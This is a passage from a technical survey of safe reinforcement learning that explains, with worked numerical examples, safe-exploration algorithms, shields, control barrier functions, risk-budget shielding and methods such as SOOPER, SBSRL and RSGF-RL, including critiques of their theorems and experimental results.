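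Murali and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every step in both phases is safe. The proof works outwards from the safe seed. If all the cells certified so far are safe and the error bounds hold, the neighbour rule adds only safe cells, and the agent never leaves the certified region.

They also prove that the reward phase falls short of the best safe policy by at most 2e/(1 − γ), where γ is the per-step discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.1, the shortfall is at most 20. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the maximum total is 100, so the guarantee is useful but not tight. Reducing e helps only a little, because e must stay above 0.08.

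The upper bound on the length of the safety phase is much less useful. An error bound of 0.1 requires 97 measurements per cell, and the proof allows a separate trip for each one. On a 20 by 20 grid where every cell is safe, the longest trip is 38 steps, so the upper bound is 38 × 400 × 97, or about 1.5 million steps. Murali and colleagues note that the agent finishes sooner in practice because each measurement also provides information about neighbouring cells.

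On a random 20 by 20 grid, CoLSafe-MDP and SNO-MDP with early stopping found similar rewards without any unsafe step. CoLSafe-MDP needed more iterations, but its computing time stayed nearly flat as the number of iterations rose from 50 to 300, so its safe region grew faster in wall-clock time. A second test used a 40 by 40 grid of Martian terrain, where about a sixth of the cells were unsafe because their slopes exceeded 29°.

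| Result on Martian terrain | CoLSafe-MDP | SNO-MDP with early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time, safety phase | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Computing time, reward phase | 35.04 s | 75.85 s |
| Mean reward of the learned policy | 0.981 | 0.567 |
| Unsafe steps | 0 | 1 |
| Reported number of certified safe states | 1,979 | 674 |

The last row cannot be right, because the grid has only 1,600 cells. The paper's claim that CoLSafe-MDP finds nearly three times as many safe states depends on that row, so the claim needs checking. The difference in reward does suggest that CoLSafe-MDP gained access to more of the terrain. SNO-MDP's one unsafe step is only weak evidence against its theorem, because Murali and colleagues set the width of its intervals by hand and had to depart from the published settings to reproduce its results. CoLSafe-MDP's clearest gain is in speed, but it needs more measurements.

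### What the agent must know and where it can never go

Unlike filters based on a verified model, SafeMDP, SNO-MDP and CoLSafe-MDP do not need a map of the forbidden states. They need to know where every action leads, a correct value for L, the noise level of the sensors and a safe seed. If the safety value changes faster than L anywhere, the agent can certify an unsafe cell as safe. The Gaussian process methods also need a bound on how irregular the safety function is. CoLSafe-MDP does not need this bound, and Murali and colleagues argue that L is easier to estimate from data than the bound is.

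The robot must also be able to measure danger before an accident happens. A slope gets steeper gradually, so the robot gets some warning. The usual collision signal gives no warning, and neither does an open stairwell in a level floor. Operators would need a graded signal instead, such as the distance to the nearest edge.

Even when all the assumptions hold, the agent may never find the best policy. An agent that takes only safe steps cannot reach a high-reward safe region cut off by unsafe states, however much data it collects. Sui and colleagues therefore measure SafeOpt against the best option it can safely reach, because no safe algorithm can be expected to find the best one overall. The guarantees for SNO-MDP and CoLSafe-MDP use a similar benchmark, so reward in regions the agent cannot safely reach does not count as lost.

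A region that is only just safe can also keep the agent from reaching safe states beyond it. In CoLSafe-MDP's grid, a cell's safety value may be up to 0.08 lower than its neighbour's. In a long corridor where the value is only 0.05 above the threshold, no measurement can rule out that the next cell is unsafe. The robot has to stop partway down the corridor, although every cell in it is safe. A smaller L would let it continue, which gives operators a reason to set L too low.

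### When actions do not always lead to the same place

On sand or ice, the same command can take a rover to different cells. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) handles this random movement when the agent knows the probabilities. If the rover aims for one cell but may skid into either of two others, it can go only if all three are certified and allow return. Allowing return now means that the rover always has an action that may take it closer to the safe region and cannot take it outside the certified cells. It may skid many times on the way back, but because the number of cells is finite, it eventually gets there.

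On a grid, the agent can check that it will be able to return to the known safe region. Shinde and colleagues drop this requirement for continuous positions because the sets of states that meet it are hard to track. Their agent checks only that the place where it is likely to land is safe, so it can end up somewhere with no safe way to continue. When it gets stuck, it can narrow its confidence intervals, which makes more states count as safe but raises the risk of an unsafe step.

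*Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2021) considers an agent that does not know the transition probabilities. The paper's example is a tightrope walker who practises on a rope a few feet off the ground before crossing between two towers. The agent knows which actions are immediately dangerous, such as stepping off the rope, but not which ones lead to a fall later. Its operators tell it which situations are analogous and how much their transition probabilities can differ. The agent plans the most promising route to its goal, practises the analogous moves inside its safe region, and sets out only once it has established that the route is safe.

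With high probability, the agent never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs, and it eventually performs almost as well as the best safe policy. These guarantees depend on demanding assumptions. The agent must know a lower limit p_min on the probability of any possible transition, so that it can be sure it has seen every possible result of a move. If p_min is 0.1, it can take 44 attempts to have a 99% chance of seeing a given result at least once. Every move on the way back from a new state must also have a close counterpart in the region the agent already knows.

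With 50 states, a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerated shortfall of 0.1, the bound on learning time is roughly ten trillion samples of each action in each state, before constants. Roderick and colleagues say they did not try to make it tight. In their experiments, on a small grid and a simple platform game, the safe agents never reached a dangerous state. Three standard learners without safety rules reached between 83 and 5,016 on average, depending on the learner and the game.

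An emergency stop can replace the return path. The MASE algorithm (Wachi et al., 2023) assumes that the agent can end the episode safely at any moment. It rules out every action that might break the safety limit. If no action is left, the agent stops, and the algorithm penalizes that state so that the agent learns to avoid it. A delivery robot at walking pace can meet this assumption if someone is there to carry it back to its dock, but a drone over open water can't stop safely, so it needs to know its way home before it sets out.

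## Blocking unsafe actions with a verified model

SafeMDP and CoLSafe-MDP guarantee safety only with probability 1 − δ, because the agent learns where the danger lies from measurements that can mislead it by chance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, by Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, argues that this is not enough when a single failure would be catastrophic, and that the probability of failure in such systems must be exactly zero.

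No number of safe trials can prove that an action will always be safe, so the designers have to supply a model that lists what can happen after each action. They put this model in a safety filter, separate from the learner. The safety proof concerns only the filter and its model, so the learner can be a neural network that nobody understands.

### Computing a safe set by hand

Suppose a cart moves along a track towards a wall. At each step it raises its speed by 1, lowers it by 1 or keeps it, and then moves as many cells as its new speed. If it brakes from speed 4, it covers 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 cells before it stops. From speed v, it covers v(v − 1)/2 cells. The safe set therefore contains every combination of speed and distance with at least v(v − 1)/2 cells left before the wall.

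At speed 4 with 5 cells left, the cart has not crashed yet, but it can no longer avoid crashing. Even if it brakes, it moves 3 cells, then 2, and hits the wall at speed 1 in the third step.

The filter checks where each action would leave the cart. At speed 4 with 10 cells left, the results are:

- Speeding up to 5 leaves 5 cells, but stopping from speed 5 takes 10, so the filter blocks it.
- Holding speed 4 leaves 6 cells, exactly enough to stop, so the filter allows it.
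- Braking to 3 leaves 7 cells, and stopping from speed 3 takes only 3, so the filter allows it.

If the cart holds its speed, the filter makes it brake at every later step, and it stops right at the wall without hitting it.

Most machines have no such formula, but a computer can find the set by elimination. It starts with every state in which the cart has not crashed. It deletes each state where every action leads to a crash or to a deleted state, and repeats this until there are no more to delete. Speed 2 with no cells left is deleted in the first round, speed 3 with 2 cells in the second, and speed 4 with 5 cells in the third. Speed 4 with 6 cells is never deleted.

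This takes little time for the cart, which has 1,000 states if there are 100 distances and 10 speeds. A cart that moves in two directions has a million states, and a drone that moves in three has a billion.

### Shields from a rule and a finite model

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought this kind of computation to reinforcement learning. One of its examples is a controller for a 100-litre hot-water tank. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and an open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The agent's task is to save energy, but nobody knows exactly how the heater's consumption depends on the water level.

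The designers write the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the level is always below 100". They also write a finite model of the tank, which has to include everything the real tank can do but can be coarse. Software then builds the shield in four steps:

1. It turns the rule into a small state machine that keeps track of how long the valve has been open or closed.
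2. It combines this machine with the model of the tank, which gives 602 states.
3. It treats the result as a game in which the agent sets the valve and an opponent chooses any water flows the model allows. It finds the states from which the agent can keep to the rule forever, whatever the opponent does.
4. It blocks every action that could lead out of these states.

The finished shield does not let the agent open the valve when the level is above 93 litres. At 94 litres, 6 more litres could flow in before the agent may close the valve again, and the tank would overflow. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank can lose 3 litres after the valve closes and before it may open again.

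The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replace an unsafe action after the agent chooses it. Replacement also works for a policy that has finished training. However, the agent may never learn to avoid the replaced actions, so the operators have to leave the shield on after training.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks an action only if the action could lead to a violation in some environment that fits both the model and everything observed so far. A vaguer model fits more environments, so the shield blocks more actions.

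In a driving test, the only information the shield needed was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The shielded car never crashed, while an unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. Building each shield took two seconds or less in the grid worlds, the driving test and the tank. But shields grow quickly, because the number of states in the rule multiplies the number of states in the model.

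### Filters for continuous motion

A finite model has to divide a robot's speeds and positions into steps. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, consider it essential that safety rules for real robots be defined over continuous states and actions. Engineers commonly build filters for continuous systems in three ways, and the cart can illustrate each.

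A control barrier function assigns each state a number that is at least zero inside a known safe set. For the cart, this number can be the spare distance, which is the number of cells left minus v(v − 1)/2. Braking leaves it unchanged, holding speed lowers it by v, and speeding up lowers it by 2v + 1. At speed 4 with 10 cells left, the spare distance is 4, so holding speed brings it to 0 and speeding up brings it to −5.

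A barrier function keeps this number from going below zero and also limits how fast it may fall. If the cart may use up at most half of its spare distance per step, it can lose only 2 of its 4 spare cells in the next step, so it has to brake immediately. The cart then slows down early instead of braking only at the edge of the safe set. The safety index of Ma and colleagues is similar, but their agent has to learn how its actions change the index, whereas the designers of a barrier function know from the start how actions change its value.

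The filter then has to replace the unsafe action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used method that solves a small optimisation problem to find the closest safe action. If the agent chooses a speed of 2 metres per second and the highest safe speed is 1.4, the filter changes it to 1.4. The filter would also change 1.6 to 1.4, and this loss of information can make learning harder.

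There may also be more than one closest safe action. If a pillar stands straight ahead, the robot can pass it on the left or the right. Designers usually avoid this problem by approximating the safe actions with a simpler region without gaps, such as the actions that pass on the left. The filter then also blocks safe actions that pass on the right.

Reachability analysis computes the largest possible safe set before the machine starts, much as the elimination method does for the cart. It can also account for disturbances if the designers know how large they can be. If a slippery floor can make the moving cart slide one extra cell per step, stopping from speed 4 takes up to 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 cells. With 10 cells left the cart is still safe, but holding its speed for another step could leave only 5, so the filter now allows only braking.

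A predictive filter checks each action as the agent proposes it, instead of computing the safe set in advance. It simulates the action followed by a backup controller, such as full braking. If the cart holds speed 4 for one step and then brakes, it covers 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 cells and stops in time. If it speeds up first, it covers 15 cells and hits the wall. The filter allows an action only if the simulation ends safely, so there is always a checked plan to fall back on. It also blocks actions that only a better controller could recover from. For example, if the backup can only brake, the filter blocks approaches from which the machine could still have swerved to safety.

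| Method | What the designers must know | How it scales |
|---|---|---|
| Shield from a finite model | A formal rule and every transition that can occur | Computing time grows with the number of model states |
| Control barrier function | A function that marks a safe set, and how actions change it | Cheap at each step, but finding the function is hard for complicated machines |
| Reachability analysis | The dynamics and the largest possible disturbance | The number of grid points multiplies with every added variable |
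| Predictive filter | The dynamics, a backup controller and states in which the machine can safely remain | No large computation in advance, but each simulation must finish before the machine acts |

Oh and colleagues report that neural networks can approximate the reachability computation for machines too complex for a grid, such as walking robots and racing cars.

### Probability zero or probability below a bound

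A filter that rules out failure completely has to guard against every possible event, however unlikely. Suppose the cart's brakes fail at random once in a million steps. At speed 1 with 1,000 cells left, the cart reaches the wall only if the brakes fail more than a thousand times in a row, which has a probability below 10^−6000. Because this probability is not zero, a filter that allows no chance of failure would never let the cart move.

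Designers avoid this by leaving such events out of the model. They assume that the brakes work, so the certainty holds only when that is true. Oh and colleagues link their requirement to the "operational design domain", an engineering term for the conditions under which a system should never have a given type of failure.

A shield can instead allow a small probability of failure, but its model must then include how likely each event is, as well as which events are possible. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows how much difference allowing some risk can make on a small grid with slippery cells and a pit. A shield that ruled out any risk of falling accepted only 2% of a reward-seeking agent's choices. Two of the paper's shields, which take the earlier steps of the episode into account, accepted about 20% when the limit on the probability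 of failure was 10%, and 94% and 97% when it was 20%.

Accepting some risk makes shields harder to design. Suppose a robot is equally likely to be sent to the east or the west aisle. Each aisle has a safe route and a shortcut with a 2% chance of a collision, and the limit on the overall collision risk is 1%. A policy that takes the shortcut in only one of the aisles has a 1% risk and meets the limit, but a policy that takes the shortcut whichever aisle the robot is sent to has a 2% risk and breaks it.

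When the robot tries to take the shortcut in the east, the shield has no information about what the robot would have done in the west. If the shield always allows shortcuts, the risk is 2%. If it blocks the shortcut in the east, it interferes with a policy that meets the limit. Heck and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, some environments have no shield that both enforces the limit and never interferes with a safe policy. With a limit of zero, a shield can always do both.

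An earlier design, the δ-shield, checks each action separately and blocks those that raise the risk too much. Small increases can add up, so it does not guarantee that the total risk stays within a limit. In a power-management test with a limit of 1%, one version left the probability of failure at 48%, the same as without a shield.

Heck and colleagues instead start with a shield that allows only the safest actions. After each episode, the shield adds the choices the agent attempted, as long as the riskiest policy it would then allow still meets the limit. In the warehouse, it would allow the shortcut in whichever aisle the robot first tried it, and block it in the other from then on. The shield updates only at the end of an episode because, as they prove, updating after every step could let unsafe policies through. On models with up to 87,000 states, their shields handled at least 700 checks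 per second.

### Probabilistic shielding with a risk budget

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve the problem of the two aisles by having the agent commit in advance to how much risk it will take in each. Their method has five steps:

1. For each state, compute the smallest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, assuming the agent acts as cautiously as possible from there on. Unsafe states themselves get the value 1. The method needs an upper bound on these values, because an underestimate could let too much risk through.
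2. Add a risk budget to the agent's state. At the start of an episode, the budget equals the limit p.
3. At every step, have the agent choose an action, or a random mixture of actions, and also a budget for each state it might reach next.
4. Allow the choice only if every next budget is at least the smallest possible risk in that state, and the average of the next budgets, weighted by their probabilities, is at most the current budget.
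5. Train the agent on this enlarged problem with any standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

In the warehouse, the robot starts with a budget of 1%. It can assign 2% to the east aisle and 0% to the west, because these average 1%. It can then take the shortcut in the east but not in the west.

The budget also shrinks as the robot takes risks. Suppose the limit is 5% and the robot comes to several shortcuts in a row, each with a 2% chance of a collision. After the first shortcut, its budget can be at most (0.05 − 0.02)/0.98, or about 3.1%. After the second, it is about 1.1%, which is too little for a third. The robot can still use the remaining budget by taking the third shortcut with a probability of 54% and the safe route otherwise. If it takes only safe routes after that, its total risk is exactly 5%.

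The safety proof relies on unsafe states having a value of 1, which means the agent can enter one only with a budget of 1. Since the average budget never rises above p, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most p. This bound holds for any policy the agent can follow in the enlarged problem, including an untrained one. It applies to each episode, so failures can still add up over training.

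Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that if the smallest risks are exact, the best policy in the enlarged problem with the shield gets as much reward in the long run as the best policy that meets the limit in the original problem. If the risks are slight overestimates, the reward approaches this level as the estimates become more accurate, provided some policy has a risk strictly below the limit.

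They tested the method on six small tasks with limits between 0.1% and 5%. In one task with a 1% limit, the agent had to cross a bridge over lava on a 20 by 20 grid where 4% of its moves went in a random direction. The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training in every task. It earned close to the maximum reward of 1 in the two bridge tasks and in two tasks where it had to reach a goal without stepping on bombs.

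CPO and a multiplier method appeared to learn the limits too, but neither earned a high reward in all the tasks. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest that these methods learn slowly when limits are very strict. When they raised the limit to 50%, CPO found the best policy in the two tasks with reported results, though it took much longer than the shielded agent. The comparison favours the shield in one respect, because it had a model of the dangers from the start, while CPO and the multiplier method had to learn them from experience.

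### Whether a model leaves anything to learn

Alshiekh and colleagues accept that the need for a model is the main downside of shielding. They consider it unavoidable, because nobody can tell which actions are safe in a given state without some knowledge of what those actions do. A natural objection is that designers who can say which actions lead to disaster already know most of what the agent is supposed to find out, and could use the same model to plan a good policy without any learning.

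Defenders of shielding reply that the model has to cover only the parts of the environment that affect safety. The tank's shield contains no information about the heater, which the agent has to learn about. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' tests, an agent learned the submarine game *Seaquest* from screen images, while the shield used only the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers it had picked up.

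Leaving out details that don't affect safety can make the model far smaller. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' largest task was a version of *Pacman* in which the agent collects coins and avoids a ghost. Their safety model left out the coins and had about 100,000 states. Each coin is either collected or not, so including 50 coins would multiply the number of states by 2⁵⁰, or about a quadrillion. Designers can reuse a filter for other tasks because it does not depend on the reward.

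The reply works best when the danger follows simple physical laws, as it does for the cart and the tank, and is weaker when the danger comes from other people. A warehouse robot can assume that anyone nearby may step in front of it, and can drive slowly enough to stop. A car that had to allow for every neighbouring driver swerving at any moment could hardly use a motorway. A less cautious model would have to predict what drivers do, and writing one may be as hard as learning to drive.

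*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) learns the safety model from samples instead. It estimates a range for the probability of each transition and builds the shield for the worst case within those ranges. For example, if a shortcut leads to no collisions in 100 trials, a 95% confidence interval for the collision risk extends from zero to 3.6%. All the intervals must be right at once, so with 10,000 possible transitions each interval must be wider, and the upper limit for the shortcut rises to 12%. After 10,000 trials without a collision, it falls to 0.13%.

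The resulting guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty. Designers still have to specify which transitions can occur or, as in Roderick and colleagues' method, the minimum probability of any transition that can occur.

In tests, these shields met the required safety level, while shields built from simple estimates often missed it when samples were few. Each measurement used only 15 test episodes and was averaged over three runs, which is too few to confirm a very low failure rate. With too little data, the ranges were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the limit. The reward approached that of a shield with a perfect model as the samples increased, up to 20,000 for every action in every state. The samples came from a simulator. A physical robot that tried every action in every state that often would cause the accidents the shield is meant to prevent.

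## Guarantees for neural networks and robots

A robot with 20 joints has far too many states for a shield computed from a finite model, or for algorithms such as OptPess-LP that count visits to each state. A neural network can control such a robot because it generalises from the states in its training data to similar ones. But proofs based on counting visits give no useful bound for a robot that never visits the same state twice.

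Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) write in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that methods with guarantees often cannot handle complex tasks, and that methods that can handle them usually fail to keep the agent safe while it learns. The researchers in this section want guarantees that extend to large, continuous problems, even if those guarantees become approximate. For a walking robot, a bound that holds up to some estimation error may be more useful than an exact one that nobody can compute.

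### Early attempts: CRABS and SAILR

Luo and Ma (2021), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, aimed for no unsafe steps during training. Their algorithm, CRABS, starts with a policy that is safe but earns almost no reward. It then trains a policy, a model of the dynamics and a barrier function together. The barrier function marks a safe region, as in the filters for continuous motion, but here a neural network learns it. During training, the algorithm searches the region for states from which the policy could leave it under some plausible model, and corrects the barrier function at those states.

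CRABS searches a continuous region for states where its barrier function fails. If no such state exists and the true dynamics are among the plausible models, the policy is safe. On simulated tasks with two to four state variables, CRABS had no violations, while earlier methods had hundreds before they earned decent rewards. However, the search can miss a state, so a barrier function that passes may still be wrong.

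*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) limits the probability of failure instead of trying to rule it out. Its algorithm, SAILR, compares each proposed action with what a backup policy, such as braking, would do. If the action is riskier by more than a set threshold, the backup takes over. Training treats each takeover as the end of the episode, so the agent learns to avoid situations that trigger the backup.

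Wagener and colleagues proved bounds on the probability of failure during training and after it, when the backup is no longer there. In their experiments, SAILR broke the constraints far less often during training than standard methods did. Wendl and colleagues point out that its guarantee on reward requires interventions to become rare over time, but the theory gives no conditions under which they do.

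### SOOPER: handing over before the budget runs out

Wendl and colleagues' own algorithm, SOOPER, also switches to a trusted "prior policy", which is safe but slow or clumsy. Operators can train this policy in a simulator or on recorded data, and SOOPER uses it as a starting point for learning.

The agent learns a model that predicts the next state and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. In practice, the model is a group of neural networks, and the uncertainty is how much their predictions differ. Each episode then works as follows:

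1. From the model, the agent estimates the future cost of taking any given action and following the prior policy afterwards. It adds a penalty for the model's uncertainty at every step, which makes the estimate pessimistic.
2. At each step, the learner proposes an action. The agent adds the cost it has incurred so far in the episode to the pessimistic future cost of that action.
3. If the sum is below the limit τ, the robot takes the action. If not, the prior policy takes control.
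4. After the episode, the agent updates its model with the new data and trains the learner in simulation.

Suppose the limit is 5 and the robot has incurred a cost of 2. It considers a narrow passage, and the pessimistic cost of entering it and then following the prior policy is 2.5. The sum is 4.5, so the robot enters. A few steps later it has incurred 2.6, and going further has a pessimistic future cost of 2.7. The sum is now 5.3, so the prior policy takes over. (Costs further in the future count for less in SOOPER's sums, but this example ignores that.)

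The learner trains inside the model, where collisions do no harm. A simulated episode ends whenever the real robot would have switched to the prior policy, and the learner then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior policy would have earned from there. If the learner earns 3 in the narrow passage before the switch and the estimate is 10, its total is 13. It therefore learns to prefer a detour that earns 20 without a switch.

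This turns a constrained problem into an ordinary reward problem, so standard deep learning methods can solve it without a multiplier. The learner also gets a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. With this bonus, SOOPER combines optimism about reward with pessimism about cost, as OptPess-LP does. It doesn't need a separate phase of exploration that ignores reward.

### What the SOOPER theorem covers

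Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. The guarantee requires a prior policy that is safe under every model consistent with the initial knowledge. It also requires the true dynamics to be smooth, with known bounds on how fast they change and how irregular they are.

In the theorem, the penalty for uncertainty is λ times the uncertainty. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, four state variables, random disturbances of size 0.1, costs of at most 1 per step and the other constants set to 1, λ is about 2,970. An uncertainty of 0.001 about the next state then adds about 3 to the cost of a step, which is otherwise at most 1. A robot with such a penalty would hardly ever leave its prior policy. In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues chose the size of the penalty themselves. A larger penalty kept the agent within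 the limit more consistently but reduced its reward.

A second theorem bounds the regret over K episodes by a term of order √K × Γ^(7/2). Γ measures how much the agent can learn about the dynamics from the data, and it grows slowly if the dynamics are very smooth. Ignoring logarithms, the bound on regret per episode shrinks only if Γ grows more slowly than the seventh root of K.

The constants are also very large. One factor depends on how unlikely the prior policy is to choose the best action. For a car with two controls that range from −1 to 1, and a prior policy whose choices have a standard deviation of 0.5, this factor is at least 3.5 million, and the bound grows with its square. The theorem describes how regret grows in the long run, but it can't be used to predict the reward of a real training run.

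### A gap in the switching rule

The safety theorem has a more serious problem, because the rule can break the limit even when the model is exact. Suppose the limit is 1 and the learner proposes a move with no immediate cost. The move leads with equal probability to a bad state, where every policy incurs a further cost of 1.9, or to a good state, where the prior policy incurs none. The average future cost is 0.95, so the rule allows the move.

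In the bad state, the prior policy takes over and the episode costs 1.9. In the good state, the learner proposes a shortcut that costs 0.9, which the rule also allows because 0.9 is below 1. The expected cost of the episode is 0.5 × 1.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.4, which is over the limit. The original move was acceptable only because the good state was expected to cost nothing, but the rule does not account for this once the robot reaches that state.

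The proof bounds the cost separately for episodes in which the prior policy takes over and those in which it doesn't. It doesn't account for the prior policy's tendency to take over in unlucky episodes, which cost more than the average that the rule checked. The proof also assumes that the prior policy keeps control until the end of the episode, whereas the published rule tests every step. In the example, the limit is violated under both versions of the rule.

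ProSh (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) avoids this problem because the agent carries a budget from state to state, as in probabilistic shielding, but the budget limits expected cost instead of the probability of failure. After each move, the agent subtracts the lowest cost it expected before the move and adds the lowest cost it can expect now. In the example, the budget falls to 1 − 0.95 + 0 = 0.05 in the good state and rises to 1 − 0.95 + 1.9 = 1.95 in the bad one, so the average is still 1. With a budget of 0.05, the agent can take the shortcut at most about 6% of the time.

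If the agent's choices would exceed its budget, ProSh mixes in the safest known action, much as S-OPS mixes in a known safe policy. A neural network called a cost critic learns from experience how low the cost can be after each action, so ProSh doesn't need a model of the dynamics. The guarantee is a bound on expected cost that depends on the critic's accuracy, so it is weak early on, when the critic has little data. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues report that ProSh nonetheless led to far fewer violations of the cost limit, even early in training. They also prove that the shield never rules out the best policy if the environment is deterministic.

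### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, using prior policies trained in simulators with slightly different physics. The race car's training simulator, for example, ignored the forces between the tyres and the ground. They compared SOOPER with SAILR and two standard methods for average-cost limits, all starting from the same prior policies. SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout training in all five tasks and earned at least about as much reward as any other method that also stayed within the limit.

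The gap in the proof did not show up in these tests, perhaps because the uncertainty penalty makes the rule cautious. The tests also averaged cost over 128 runs, so a few bad runs could go unnoticed.

In tests where simulated episodes did not end at the switch to the prior policy, the agent still incurred high costs in two tasks because it got no signal that it was triggering that policy. With the full method, the agent used the prior policy less and less as it learned.

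In another test, a simulated robot had to reach a goal half the usual size. An agent that started from a policy trained on the larger goal learned quickly. Another agent started from the same policy but used simple braking as its backup. It stayed within the limit but learned more slowly. Agents that learned from scratch did not succeed within 200 episodes. A prior policy that can already do part of the task therefore helps by limiting the cost and giving the learner a starting point.

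Wendl and colleagues also trained a small remote-controlled race car on a real track. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres, and a controller set its steering and throttle 60 times per second. Hitting a tyre incurred a cost that depended on the car's kinetic energy, so harder hits had higher costs. Leaving the track area also incurred a cost. Over five training runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward of the prior policy and stayed within the cost limit throughout. A second version, which started with a policy trained on 25,000 recorded steps from the real car, also improved while staying within the limit.

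These are real results on hardware, where delays and measurement errors make control hard. But five training runs say little about rare accidents.

### Checking a policy against many possible models

SOOPER allows for errors in its model by adding a penalty. SBSRL, the algorithm in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026), instead draws many possible models at random and requires the policy to meet a slightly tightened limit in all of them. If at least one sampled model is close enough to the truth, a policy that meets the tightened limit in all of them is safe in reality. SBSRL chooses the whole policy before the episode starts and doesn't switch midway, so it avoids the gap in SOOPER's rule.

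The number of sampled models that the proof requires grows exponentially with the number of state variables and also depends on how close a sampled model must be to the truth. For a robot with four state variables, an irregularity bound of 1, a closeness term of 2 and a failure probability of 1%, the formula requires about 101,000 models. With eight state variables, it requires about 2.2 billion.

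Even this is optimistic, because the limit tightens with the square of the episode length. With 100 steps, costs of at most 1 per step, four state variables and disturbances of size 0.1, it tightens by 200,000 times the allowed error in the model. To tighten the limit by no more than 1, the closest sample must be within 0.000005 of the truth, which makes the closeness term larger. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the required number of samples can be large, but they found that far fewer were enough in practice.

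SBSRL also replaces the exploration bonus with a constraint. The policy must visit states uncertain enough to teach the agent something, and if the most rewarding safe policy already does this, the constraint has no effect. Exploration stops when no safe policy can teach the agent enough, which Vignola and colleagues prove happens after a finite number of episodes. The final policy is close to the best one the agent can reach through a series of small, safe changes to its initial policies.

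Like SBSRL, ActSafe (As and colleagues, 2025) guarantees a safe average cost during learning. It spends its first episodes exploring without regard to reward, then switches to the most rewarding policy known to be safe. On a simulated pendulum, SBSRL found a good policy faster than versions of ActSafe that explored for three or five episodes. SBSRL also met the cost limit at every stage on this task and on a similar one with a cart. A version of SBSRL that checked safety only in the average model exceeded the cost limit on both tasks.

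Vignola and colleagues trained SBSRL on a real race car, starting from recorded driving data. In three training runs, it earned more reward than its initial policy without breaking the limit. A version that used the average cost estimate had higher costs.

### RSGF-RL: limiting each update

A walking robot is harder to model than a car, because its feet keep hitting and leaving the ground. RSGF-RL, the algorithm in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, needs no model. It takes the current policy's parameters and finds the change x that stays as close as possible to the one that most improves reward, subject to

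α × V + g · x + (β/2) × |x|² ≤ 0

V is the expected cost minus the limit, so it is negative when the policy is safe. The gradient g shows how fast the cost rises as each parameter changes, and α and β are positive constants. The algorithm then moves the parameters a small step in the direction x.

Suppose the policy has one parameter, g is 2, and α and β are 1. The reward would improve most with x = 1. If V is −0.5, x can be at most about 0.24, so the policy can become slightly riskier. If V is 0, x cannot be positive. If V is 0.5, x must be at most −0.27, so the policy has to become safer even if this reduces reward. If the values are exact and the steps are small enough, a policy that starts within the limit never leaves it.

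In practice, the agent has to estimate V and g from its episodes. Its estimates contain sampling error, which shrinks as it collects more episodes, and possibly bias, which doesn't. Standard deep learning methods accept some bias in return for less noise. RSGF-RL's theorem allows for both, and bounds the excess over the limit by

b + ε + (√P × b′ + ε)² / (2α(β − L × h))

Here ε is the sampling error, b is the bias in the cost estimate and b′ is the bias in each coordinate of the gradient. P is the number of parameters, h is the largest step size and L is how fast the gradient can change. If the first policy exceeds the limit, the excess shrinks towards this bound during training. Operators can guarantee the original limit by training with one that is stricter by the size of the bound.

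More data can remove ε but not the bias, whose effect grows with the size of the network. With 100,000 parameters, a bias of 0.001 in each coordinate contributes about 0.32 to the term in brackets. With a sampling error of 0.05, α = 0.1 and β − L × h = 1, the last term of the bound is then about 0.67, compared with 0.0125 without the bias.

### How many episodes the theorem needs

The theorem also specifies how many episodes the agent must run before each update. If no single estimate of the cost or of a gradient coordinate exceeds 1 in size, the required number is the larger of

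- 2 × log(4/δ′) / ε² for the cost
- 2P × log(4P/δ′) / ε² for the gradient

Here δ′ is the failure probability for one update. These probabilities add up over training, as in Chen and colleagues' method, so δ′ must be very small. With ε = 0.05 and δ′ = 10⁻⁶, the cost estimate needs about 12,000 episodes per update, which a simulator can run.

The gradient estimate needs far more episodes. For a policy with 100,000 parameters, the formula gives about 2.1 billion episodes per update, or about 680 years of robot time at ten seconds per episode. The number is this high because the proof requires the total error across all 100,000 coordinates to stay below 0.05 and allows each coordinate to be as noisy as its bound permits.

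The paper's tests used far less data than this. In the test that trained a humanoid robot to squat, each update used 24 steps from each of 4,096 simulated robots, equivalent to about 200 full episodes. A single update that met the theorem's condition would need roughly 1,800 times as many episodes as the whole training run, which used about 1.2 million.

### Humanoid and drone tests

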